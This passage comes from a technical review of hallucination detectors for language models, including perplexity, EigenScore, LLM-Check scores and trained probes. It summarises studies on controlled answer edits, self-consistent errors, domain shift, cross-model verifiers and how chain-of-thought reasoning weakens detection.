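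Perplexity has done better in some tests of this kind. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scored short passages from RAGTruth, which vary less in length than whole answers. Perplexity reached 0.597 to 0.666, compared with about 0.55 for length. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, matched supported and unsupported answers by word count across four models and two question sets. Length alone then scored 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity scored 0.81 to 0.91. However, the unsupported answers in that test came from deliberate edits. On 875 human-labelled RAGTruth answers, perplexity averaged only 0.584.

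## What controlled edits to answers reveal

Right and wrong answers in a benchmark often differ in length, wording and subject as well as in truth, so it is hard to tell which difference affects a score. Yeats and colleagues instead made controlled edits to correct answers. They tested the Hidden Score, the Attention Score and matrix entropy, but not perplexity or EigenScore.

### Five edits to a correct answer

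The experiment uses 550 questions with numerical answers. Of these, 400 ask for the product of two numbers between 40 and 59, 70 ask for the year of a historical event, and 80 ask how often a word appears in a list. Every correct answer follows the same template, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the questions and answers by teacher forcing.

Each edit has three levels of severity:

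| Edit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product | Off by 1 to 9 | Off by 10 to 99 | Off by 100 to 999 |
| Wrong year | Off by 1 to 5 | Off by 6 to 20 | Off by 21 to 50 |
| Wrong count | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 |
| Hedging | "probably" before the number | "maybe" | "not" |
| Irrelevance | Answers a similar question | Answers a less similar question | Answers a question from another subject |
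| Contradiction | Two answers, the last one correct | Three answers | Four answers |
| Early stop | Ends after 90% of the text | After 80% | After 70% |

Some of these edits make an answer unhelpful rather than false. An irrelevant answer is correct for the question it restates, and an answer that stops early enough leaves out the number.

Matrix entropy comes from work on how models represent text at different layers, including that of Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*. Like the Hidden Score, it starts with the dot products between the tokens' hidden states. It divides each eigenvalue of that table by their total, which gives shares $q_i$, and takes the entropy of the shares:

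$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \ln q_i$$

The Gram matrix of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so the shares are equal and the matrix entropy is 0.69. If the vectors' dot product is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.20. Doubling every hidden state changes the Hidden Score but not matrix entropy. However, matrix entropy isn't corrected for the number of tokens $m$, and its maximum, $\ln m$, grows with $m$.

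### Wrong numbers

The table shows the AUROC for the smallest and largest numerical errors. The pooled set mixes 75 multiplication questions with all the date and counting questions.

| Subject | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Dates | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Counting | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.53 |
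| Pooled | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

Larger errors were generally easier to detect, but the subject mattered more. The Hidden Score was far better at detecting multiplication answers off by less than ten than years off by decades. On counting questions, its performance was close to chance even at its best layer.

Every figure comes from the best of the model's 32 layers, chosen separately for each subject and edit. For the largest errors, the best layer was 30 or 31 in multiplication and mostly between 14 and 16 in the other two subjects. A detector for all three subjects would have to use one layer throughout or identify the subject first.

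### Contradictory answers look safest

For the other edits, Yeats and colleagues report AUROCs only at the most severe level. These are the pooled results:

| Edit | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" before the number | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Irrelevance | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Contradiction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means that a randomly chosen self-contradicting answer had a lower Hidden Score than a randomly chosen correct one 97% of the time. LLM-Check flags high scores, so it would rank answers that give three wrong numbers before the right one as the least likely to be hallucinations. This reversal held at every layer, since 0.03 and 0.08 are the highest values any layer reached. Flagging low scores instead would catch the contradictions but miss most of the irrelevant answers.

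Length and repetition could explain this result even if the scores don't detect contradiction. Under the uniform attention described earlier, a 15-token question with a 20-token answer would have an Attention Score of −2.63. Writing the answer four times would lower the score to −3.59, and cutting the last 30% of a single answer would raise it to −2.46. The observed scores moved in the same directions. Repetition should lower both LLM-Check scores further, because later copies can attend to earlier ones and their hidden states add little new volume.

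Matrix entropy moved the opposite way, rising for the long contradictory answers and falling for the shortened ones. Length could also explain this, because Skean and colleagues found that raw entropy rises with the length of the prompt. Scoring the correct answer written four times would help show whether the contradiction matters, but Yeats and colleagues report no such test.

The strong results for irrelevance have a similar weakness. A normal answer in this template repeats the question word for word, while an irrelevant one restates a question that appears nowhere in the prompt. The scores may therefore be detecting the missing repetition. The Hidden Score detected irrelevance best at the first layer, where a hidden state still depends mostly on the token itself, which supports this reading. An answer that gave only the number would not contain this clue.

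Putting "not" before the correct number makes the statement false, so the hedging result isn't really about hedging. In slides for a talk, Yeats and colleagues call the Hidden Score and Attention Score good detectors of under-confidence, but in the paper's appendix they write that the scores are not strongly correlated with verbal confidence.

The direction of the effect can also depend on the model. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, measured self-attention while models wrote their own answers. Hallucinated answers had higher self-attention in most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B but lower self-attention in most heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where the difference was less statistically significant. Yeats and colleagues used the same Llama model, and in their experiment wrong numbers raised the Attention Score. A direction learned from edited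 answers may therefore be wrong for answers the same model writes itself.

### Domain shift

The Attention Score reached 0.86, 0.75 and 0.65 on the largest errors in the three subjects, but only 0.60 when Yeats and colleagues pooled them. They attribute the drop to domain shift, meaning that typical scores differ from subject to subject. Take these made-up scores:

| Subject | Right answers | Wrong answers |
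|---|---|---|
| Dates | −5.2, −5.1 | −5.0, −4.9 |
| Multiplication | −4.2, −4.1 | −4.0, −3.9 |

Within each subject, every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, so the AUROC is 1. In the pooled set, both wrong dates score lower than both correct products, so the detector orders only 12 of the 16 pairs of wrong and right answers correctly, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. No single threshold separates right from wrong answers in the pooled set either. A threshold of −5.05 flags every product, including the correct ones, and one of −4.05 misses every wrong date.

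The same reasoning explains nearly all of the drop in the experiment. Only about a third of the pooled pairs of a wrong and a right answer come from the same subject. If the subjects' score ranges did not overlap, the remaining pairs would average 0.5, because the answer from the higher-scoring subject would always score higher, whether it was right or wrong. Combining that 0.5 with the results for each subject gives a pooled AUROC of 0.57 for the Hidden Score and 0.58 for the Attention Score, compared with reported values of 0.57 and 0.60.

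Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. If the model makes most of its mistakes in the subject with the highest scores, a detector that only tells subjects apart will have a good AUROC. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) therefore also compares right and wrong answers to the same question. EigenScore gives each question a single score, so it would get exactly 0.5 on this measure.

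These results cast doubt on the claim by Sriramanan and colleagues that the Attention Score is consistent across domains. They based the claim on the similar means given earlier, which ranged from −4.94 for assistant conversations to −5.12 for texts based on structured data. Even that gap could cause a detector to misrank answers. If wrong answers scored 0.10 higher than right ones on average, a typical wrong answer in the structured-data group would score about −5.07 and a typical right answer in the conversation group about −4.99, so the detector would rank the right answer as more suspect.

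A change of domain can make detection worse even when the evaluator never mixes scores from different domains. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Attention Score on six sources of questions, with Qwen3-8B reading the answers. They chose the layer on one source and then tested it on each of the other five. The average AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60, depending on the source used to choose the layer, and was about 0.05 lower than on the sources used for the choice. Since each test covered a single source, differences in typical scores between sources cannot explain the drop.

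### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Yeats and colleagues propose a repair called perturbation normalization, which compares each answer with altered copies of itself. The program finds the number in the answer and makes six copies, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to it. The model reads all seven versions. The program then subtracts the average score of the copies, $\mu$, from the original score $s$ and divides by the copies' standard deviation:

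$$s^* = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(s_i-\mu)^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of copy $i$. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, all of which are wrong. A wrong answer should not stand out in this way, as in this made-up example:

| Original answer | Its score | Scores of the six copies | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2438 (right) | −4.30 | −4.22, −4.21, −4.20, −4.20, −4.19, −4.18 | −7.7 |
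| 2439 (wrong) | −4.20 | −4.30, −4.22, −4.21, −4.20, −4.19, −4.18 | 0.4 |

The score of −4.30 in the second set of copies belongs to 2438, the correct answer. If another subject's scores were all one point higher, the normalized scores would stay the same, so one threshold could work for both subjects.

On the pooled set with the smallest errors, normalization raised the Hidden Score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96, matrix entropy's from 0.55 to 0.96, and the Attention Score's from 0.55 to 0.89. It removed differences between questions within a subject as well as differences between subjects. If the Hidden Score had stayed at chance in counting, the pooled AUROC could have reached only about 0.94, even with perfect results in every other subject. The hidden states must therefore have contained some information about wrong counts, which larger differences between questions had obscured.

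The choice of copies suits this test unusually well because the copies often include the correct answer. Every wrong count at level 1 is off by one, so the correct count is always among them. If the researchers drew the errors evenly from the stated ranges, the copies also include the correct answer for about 60% of the wrong years and a third of the wrong products. About two thirds of the wrong answers in the pooled set would then have been compared directly with the right one. For larger errors, the copies include the correct answer only when a count is off by 2. Yeats and colleagues also show good separation for larger errors, but they give no AUROC for them.

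The repair takes seven readings instead of one, and someone has to locate the answer and know how to alter it. Yeats and colleagues suggest that another language model could find the answer in ordinary text. Choosing the alternatives may be harder. Adding 2 to a year gives a plausible wrong year, but no equivalent rule exists for a person's name or the cause of a disease. A wrong answer may look good beside implausible alternatives, and a right answer may no longer stand out if one of the alternatives is also correct. A biography with thirty claims would need a separate set of alternatives for each claim.

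A simpler method would compare the probabilities the model gives to the same seven numbers, much as Claim-Conditioned Probability, described earlier, uses token probabilities. Without this comparison, the experiment cannot show whether hidden states or attention maps add anything to those probabilities.

The whole experiment also relies on text Llama did not write. Yeats and colleagues argue that the recorded values are a reasonable substitute for those of natural hallucinations, because the model has no "awareness" that the answers are not its own. But they chose the wrong numbers at random. As with the inserted errors in LLM-Check's own tests, good results may not carry over to the mistakes Llama makes by itself.

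## Errors the model repeats with confidence

A model sometimes makes the same mistake every time it answers a question. For example, LLaMA-7B credited the Detroit Red Wings with the most Stanley Cups in all ten sampled answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors.

The model first answers a question by always picking the most probable token, then answers it 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. Under their definition, an error is self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and all 16 answers mean the same thing, according to the test that semantic entropy uses. Any other wrong first answer is an inconsistent error. Llama-3.1-70B judged which answers were wrong, and a manual check disagreed with it on one answer in 300.

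### Repeated errors survive scaling

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on science (SciQ) and trivia questions, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

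To compare how hard the two kinds are to detect, the researchers built one test set containing only self-consistent errors and another containing only inconsistent ones. Both had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. These are the AUROCs on SciQ, where "varying" stands for inconsistent errors and "repeated" for self-consistent ones:

| Model | Log-probability, varying | Log-probability, repeated | Semantic entropy, varying | Semantic entropy, repeated |
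|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

The log-probability score, which ranks answers the same way perplexity does, is still weakly able to detect these errors for three of the four models, but for Qwen2.5-7B it does slightly worse than guessing.

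The AUROC of semantic entropy can fall below 0.5 because of how the test set is built. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, no right answer can score lower. Right answers that also have zero entropy tie with the errors, and each tie counts as half a success. Right answers with varied samples have higher entropy than the errors, so they count as failures. If 90% of the right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

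The same argument applies to EigenScore, which Tan and colleagues did not test. Errors repeated word for word score close to the minimum, as the Red Wings answer did, and feature clipping improved detection only slightly. The argument is weaker for errors that keep their meaning but change their wording. Even so, EigenScore would catch those only if their wording varied more than that of right answers.

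LLM-Check computes its scores from a single answer, so they could in principle differ between an error the model repeats and a truth it repeats. Tan and colleagues did not test these scores.

The growing share of self-consistent errors can make a detector look worse on a better model. The AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for self-consistent errors and for other errors, weighted by each kind's share. With the figures for semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B, it would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.63 if three fifths were.

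### How common repeated errors are

The share of errors that are repeated depends heavily on how repetition is defined. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, took only three samples per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two of them gave a similar answer. Across three sets of questions, 62% to 67% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 59% to 77% of Qwen2.5-7B's were repeated by this looser standard. When the researchers required answers to imply each other instead of sharing words, the ranges fell to 37% to 56% for Llama and 23% to 42% for Qwen. Some responses counted as errors contain no false claim. In one example, Llama said three times that it could not determine which cathedral the question meant.

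Disagreement among the samples detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 and other errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. Darshan and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, because agreement among the same samples decides which group an error belongs to. They therefore tried other measures, including the average distance between vectors that a small separate model computes from the answers. EigenScore is based on a similar idea but uses the answering model's own hidden states. For Llama and Qwen, the average distance had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.69 on repeated errors and 0.63 to 0.89 on the others. This gap is smaller, but it appeared for every model and dataset.

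Agreement between samples is also a poor guarantee that the answer to a hard question is correct. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions on which all samples agreed. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people ran GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model was confidently wrong for everyone who ran the question in 28% of the distinct cases, and for at least one person in 50%. A few of those questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct. Reordering the options also lowered the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

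A model can make a confident error on a question it is able to answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different instructions. The models got 3% to 14% of them wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

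Simhi and colleagues measured certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions still counted as confident, depending on the model, measure and dataset. Instruction tuning made this worse for Mistral. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's had at least 0.9. Many correct answers counted as uncertain.

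### Confident guesses from learned associations

A model can make confident errors when a pattern that usually holds in its training text doesn't hold in the case at hand. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such patterns for *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by generating profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with details such as birthplace and employer, and linking surnames to some of these details. A surname ending in "kov", for instance, might go with a Russian birthplace. The strength of the link is $\rho$, the probability that the surname determines the detail. Otherwise the program picks the detail at random.

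The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on 10,000 of the profiles and further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing open model, on similar text. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of people who were not. For the small models, they invented the unknown people by changing the middle names of known ones. An answer about an unknown person counts as a hallucination in this test, because the model has no facts to base it on.

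Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces, each one token long, and the model has learned the surname pattern perfectly. For an unknown person, it gives the typical birthplace a probability of 0.109 when $\rho$ is 0.1 and 0.901 when $\rho$ is 0.9, so the perplexity of the guess falls from 9.2 to 1.11. A perfectly memorized birthplace has a perplexity of 1. When $\rho$ is 0.9, a birthplace that the model has memorized slightly imperfectly can therefore look more suspect than a guess.

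This study tested part of LLM-Check. The detectors in the study were perplexity, logit entropy, windowed entropy, the Attention Score and linear probes on hidden states. Some did well when $\rho$ was zero, but performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose toward 0.9, both in the models trained from scratch and in SmolLM2. In a variant that linked the wording of a question to the kind of detail it asked for, perplexity's AUROC started near 1 and then collapsed. The study did not test the Hidden Score or EigenScore.

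Wang and colleagues could not set $\rho$ in real training data, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer by the number that mention either. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the reference answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" is 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one.

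The researchers sorted the answers of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into five groups by this overlap. All the detectors got worse as the overlap rose, and in the highest group most were barely better than guessing. The results are plotted only as curves, so it is hard to compare the detectors exactly. The groups may also differ in topic or difficulty, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments with fictional people. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers measured only stated confidence and agreement among ten answers, and both rose with the overlap.

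The paper also proves a result for kernel regression, a method that predicts a new case from its similarity to training examples. Each label is +1 or −1. In one region of the data, a pattern gives the label correctly 99% of the time, so the best average prediction there has a size of

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98$$

up to its sign. In another region the labels are random and the best prediction is 0. The detector treats the size of a prediction as the model's confidence and flags anything below a fixed threshold.

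Under technical assumptions, a model that fits every training label and still predicts new cases well will approach a confidence of 0.98 on unseen cases in the patterned region. A detector with any confidence threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept those cases as if the model had memorized them. A model that only memorizes would give unseen cases a confidence of zero, which would make them easy to flag, but it would not generalize.

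The theorem has limited relevance to false answers, because the confident guess is right 99% of the time in the patterned region. The detector cannot tell a remembered fact from a good guess, or identify the one case in a hundred that breaks the pattern. The link from kernel regression to language models also depends on an approximation for very wide networks, and the theorem does not cover scores computed from attention maps.

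### Do hidden states record truth or recall?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's hidden states mostly record whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the statement is true. If so, a confident error may not be detectable from them. In the paper's example, Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago, and this association can produce both the true statement that he studied there and the false one that he was born there.

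The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If they changed more than they did on average for correct answers, the error counted as associated with the person. Otherwise it was unassociated, more like a guess that would fit anyone. For Llama, the AUROCs against correct answers were:

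| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Trained probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Associated errors resemble correct answers in this study partly because the blocking test selects errors that, like correct answers, depend on the name. But the last-token hidden states of associated errors also overlapped almost completely with those of correct answers, while those of unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

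The hard cases, associated errors, occur mostly with famous people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia views, about 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most views, the figures were 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore rise from about 1% of all errors to nearly 30%, so a detector that works well on obscure subjects could do much worse on popular ones.

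Other results suggest that hidden states contain more than how strongly the model recalls an answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy but 0.77 to 0.92 for trained probes. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on self-consistent errors in one of their two datasets and tested them on the other, the AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.79. Probes that had only memorized their training topics would not transfer this well, though these probes could still be detecting something like question difficulty.

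This gives little support to the Hidden Score, which uses a fixed formula to reduce all the hidden states to one volume. A probe can be trained on examples to detect whatever pattern in thousands of numbers separates right answers from wrong ones, and that pattern may not affect the volume.

### False alarms on correct but varied answers

The opposite failure, a high perplexity for a correct answer, occurs when a model spreads its probability over several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the example of naming an animal that lives in the desert. If the model divides its probability evenly among $N$ good answers, each has a probability of $1/N$ and a negative log-probability of $\ln N$. With 20 one-token animals, a correct answer has a perplexity of 20. If a model split its probability evenly between two one-token names for the composer of a piece of music, its answer would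 have a perplexity of only 2, even if both names were wrong.

EigenScore shares this weakness with open-ended questions, but it was not among the 16 methods the study tested, and neither was LLM-Check.

The study wrote 539 questions in three versions. The first version has one correct answer, and the second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, so the model should ask what the user means. The table gives averages over five models, on the earlier scale from 0 (random discarding) to 1 (the best possible):

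| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

Every method's average dropped when several answers were correct, although some methods improved slightly for two of the models. Answer lengths were similar across the versions, so length does not explain the drop.

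When questions were unclear, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their answers received lower (less suspect) scores than ordinary wrong answers.

Some questions produce varied answers because they have more than one reasonable reading. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a question about a number of levels that has two valid answers, 256 (the total) and 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising). A predictor trained on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error for this question. On ambiguous datasets, the probability of a single answer often predicted errors better than semantic entropy did.

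Grouping answers by meaning does not solve the problem, because correct answers can differ in meaning. Asked where the Louvre is, a model might say "in Paris", "in France" and "in Europe". Each answer implies the next, but not the reverse, so semantic entropy puts each in its own group. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes tracking which answers imply or contradict each other.

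Creative requests are the extreme case. Ten poems on the same subject should all differ, and there is no reference answer to label them against. *Why Don't You Know?* covers only short factual questions, so it doesn't measure how often a detector would flag a poem.

### A probe on a second model

Different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, Llama may have answered correctly, made a different error or answered inconsistently. Simhi and colleagues likewise found little overlap between models' errors on questions the models could answer.

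Tan and colleagues use this in a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the finished answer by teacher forcing. One trained probe scores the answering model's hidden states and another scores the verifier's, and the final score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{answering model}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose it on separate validation data. These are the AUROCs for self-consistent errors, with probes trained and tested on the same dataset:

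| Answering model | SciQ, own probe | SciQ, with verifier | TriviaQA, own probe | TriviaQA, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

When the training and test data came from different datasets, the verifier added between 0.05 and 0.10.

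Some of the gain probably comes from the verifier being larger, not just from its being a different model. Qwen2.5-14B verified the three other models' answers and Llama-3.1-70B verified Qwen2.5-14B's, so the verifier was always larger than the answering model. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B's SciQ answers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and the 70-billion one raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best $\lambda$ was 1, which means the method did not use the answering model's hidden states. The paper does not compare the method with asking the larger model the question and checking whether the answers agree.

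*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found that a probe can detect hallucinated entities in another model's text. Its AUROCs on that text were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on text from the probe's own model.

Unlike perplexity, EigenScore and LLM-Check, the method needs labelled answers to train both probes. Tan and colleagues sampled 15 extra answers per wrong answer to find the self-consistent errors, then trained on sets where every error was self-consistent. A working system would face these errors mixed with inconsistent ones, and the tests do not show how one probe trained on the mixture would perform.

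Once trained, the method needs one extra pass through the verifier for each answer, whereas earlier ways of checking one model against another needed 10 to 20 extra generations. The verifier must still be held in memory, which at two bytes per parameter takes about 28 GB for a 14-billion-parameter model and 140 GB for a 70-billion one. The larger verifiers, which need more memory and computation, worked best in these tests.

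## Reasoning chains, long answers and closed models

Most tests so far have used short answers from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and people ask them for reports and code as well as facts, often through an interface that returns only text.

### Reasoning before the answer

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers train reasoning models to write one, and most other models will write one when given a prompt such as "Think about it step by step".

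Reasoning can make perplexity less informative because the model bases its final answer on text it has just written. If the reasoning dates a treaty to 1648, the model will repeat 1648 in its answer with probability close to 1, whether or not the date is right. Any uncertainty appears in the token probabilities earlier, where the model first generated the year.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how step-by-step reasoning affects hallucination detection on multiple-choice science questions. With reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, and the entropy of its probabilities for the options fell by 72%. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers from those probabilities fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, the AUROC fell from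 78.2% to 70.2%. Part of the drop may occur because reasoning mostly corrects answers the model was unsure about, leaving the confident errors, which are harder to detect.

The main experiment tested eight detectors on longer answers, using three reasoning prompts, four models and four datasets. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. Perplexity got worse in 64 of its 96 comparisons, the Hidden Score in 53, EigenScore in 48 and the Attention Score in 41. Reasoning fairly consistently made perplexity a worse detector, but had no clear overall effect on EigenScore or the Attention Score.

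The choice of labels also affected which detector looked best. The table gives average AUROCs for the DeepSeek model on three question sets. For the "off" columns, the researchers forced the model to leave its reasoning section empty.

| Score | Word-match labels, reasoning off | Word-match labels, reasoning on | Similarity labels, reasoning off | Similarity labels, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
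| Perplexity | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| EigenScore | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Hidden Score | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Attention Score | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

With reasoning on, the Attention Score is the best of the four scores under one kind of label and the worst under the other. The study reports no AUROC below 0.5, even for scores that perform close to chance, so the researchers may have chosen the direction of each score after seeing the results.

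### A test on long reasoning chains

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* tested detectors on reasoning chains that averaged between 1,000 and 1,400 tokens. It used 1,515 questions about RFCs, the documents that specify internet protocols, with five answers to each. The researchers labelled the answers by checking them against the RFCs and kept only questions on which repeated answers largely agreed. They computed the internal scores with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

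| Detector | AUROC | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Logit entropy | 53.1% ± 5.4 | Minutes |
| Attention Score | 45.9% ± 7.1 | Minutes |
| Hidden Score | 50.1% ± 4.8 | Minutes |
| SelfCheckGPT | 71.4% ± 1.2 | Hours |
| Semantic entropy | 85.2% ± 0.6 | Days |

The study did not test perplexity, and the most similar measure in its table is logit entropy. It treats weak self-attention and low Hidden Scores as signs of hallucination, the opposite of LLM-Check's reading. Reversing the direction would raise the Attention Score's AUROC only to 54.1%, still within the stated margin of chance, and would make no difference to the Hidden Score, whose AUROC is 50.1%.

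The Hidden Score flagged 92% of the wrong examples (its recall), but it must also have flagged about 69% of the right ones. The second figure follows from its recall, its accuracy of 61.6% and its F1 score, which implies equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

The comparison has a flaw that could affect every detector. In one pair of groups, the hallucinated answers are to simple requests, such as for an RFC's author or publication date, while the correct answers are to complicated "why" questions. The hallucinated answers average 211 tokens and the correct ones 621. This mismatch may have helped semantic entropy, and it could equally have hidden a weak signal in the internal scores.

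Even without this flaw, it would be hard to detect hallucinations from a single score for the whole chain, because an average mixes a few false claims with many true ones and includes mistakes the model later withdrew. In the group with simple requests, a hallucinated chain contained about 53 claims, of which only 13% were false. The model later corrected or rejected 54% of the errors it had introduced from its own knowledge.

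Scoring only the end of the text has a different problem, which is that a model can become more confident as it builds on an early mistake. The researchers measured uncertainty in each half of the outputs with Claim-Conditioned Probability, which tries to remove uncertainty about wording. The average fell from 0.320 in the first half to 0.285 in the second.

Some signs of hallucination are visible in the text. The same hallucinated chains averaged 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 17 in the correct ones, although the two sets answered different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Zollicoffer and Vu (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, built a detector from trends in hedging, the length of reasoning steps and how far the vocabulary of different responses converges. It matched or outperformed existing detectors on unaltered chains.

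Zollicoffer and Vu also propose two ways to check whether a detector evaluates the reasoning. The first replaces the final answer with the correct answer and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The second deletes the steps that state the answer. If a detector's performance collapses after either edit, it was relying on the answer rather than the reasoning.

### Mathematics, code and tool use

*OpenHalDet* compared perplexity and EigenScore on a wider range of tasks. It sampled five responses at a temperature of 1 for EigenScore, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer by comparing it with reference solutions. These are AUROCs in percent:

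| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore | Qwen3-14B, perplexity | Qwen3-14B, EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 76.0 | 62.0 | 67.2 | 59.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.3 | 72.1 | 77.6 | 82.0 |
| Problems using scientific theorems | 64.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 66.0 |
| Writing code | 63.8 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 53.7 |
| Calling software tools | 83.2 | 62.2 | 79.9 | 68.2 |

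Perplexity does best on tool calls, where the model chooses a tool and writes the call in a fixed format. The format leaves few ways to word the call, so a low probability is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the choice of tool. A trained probe did better, at 93.2% for Llama and 88.0% for Qwen.

The results for code are much less certain. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has 164 problems, and the benchmark keeps a fifth of them, about 33, for testing. The published values for Qwen3-8B are consistent with 11 answers in one class and 22 in the other. With that split, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

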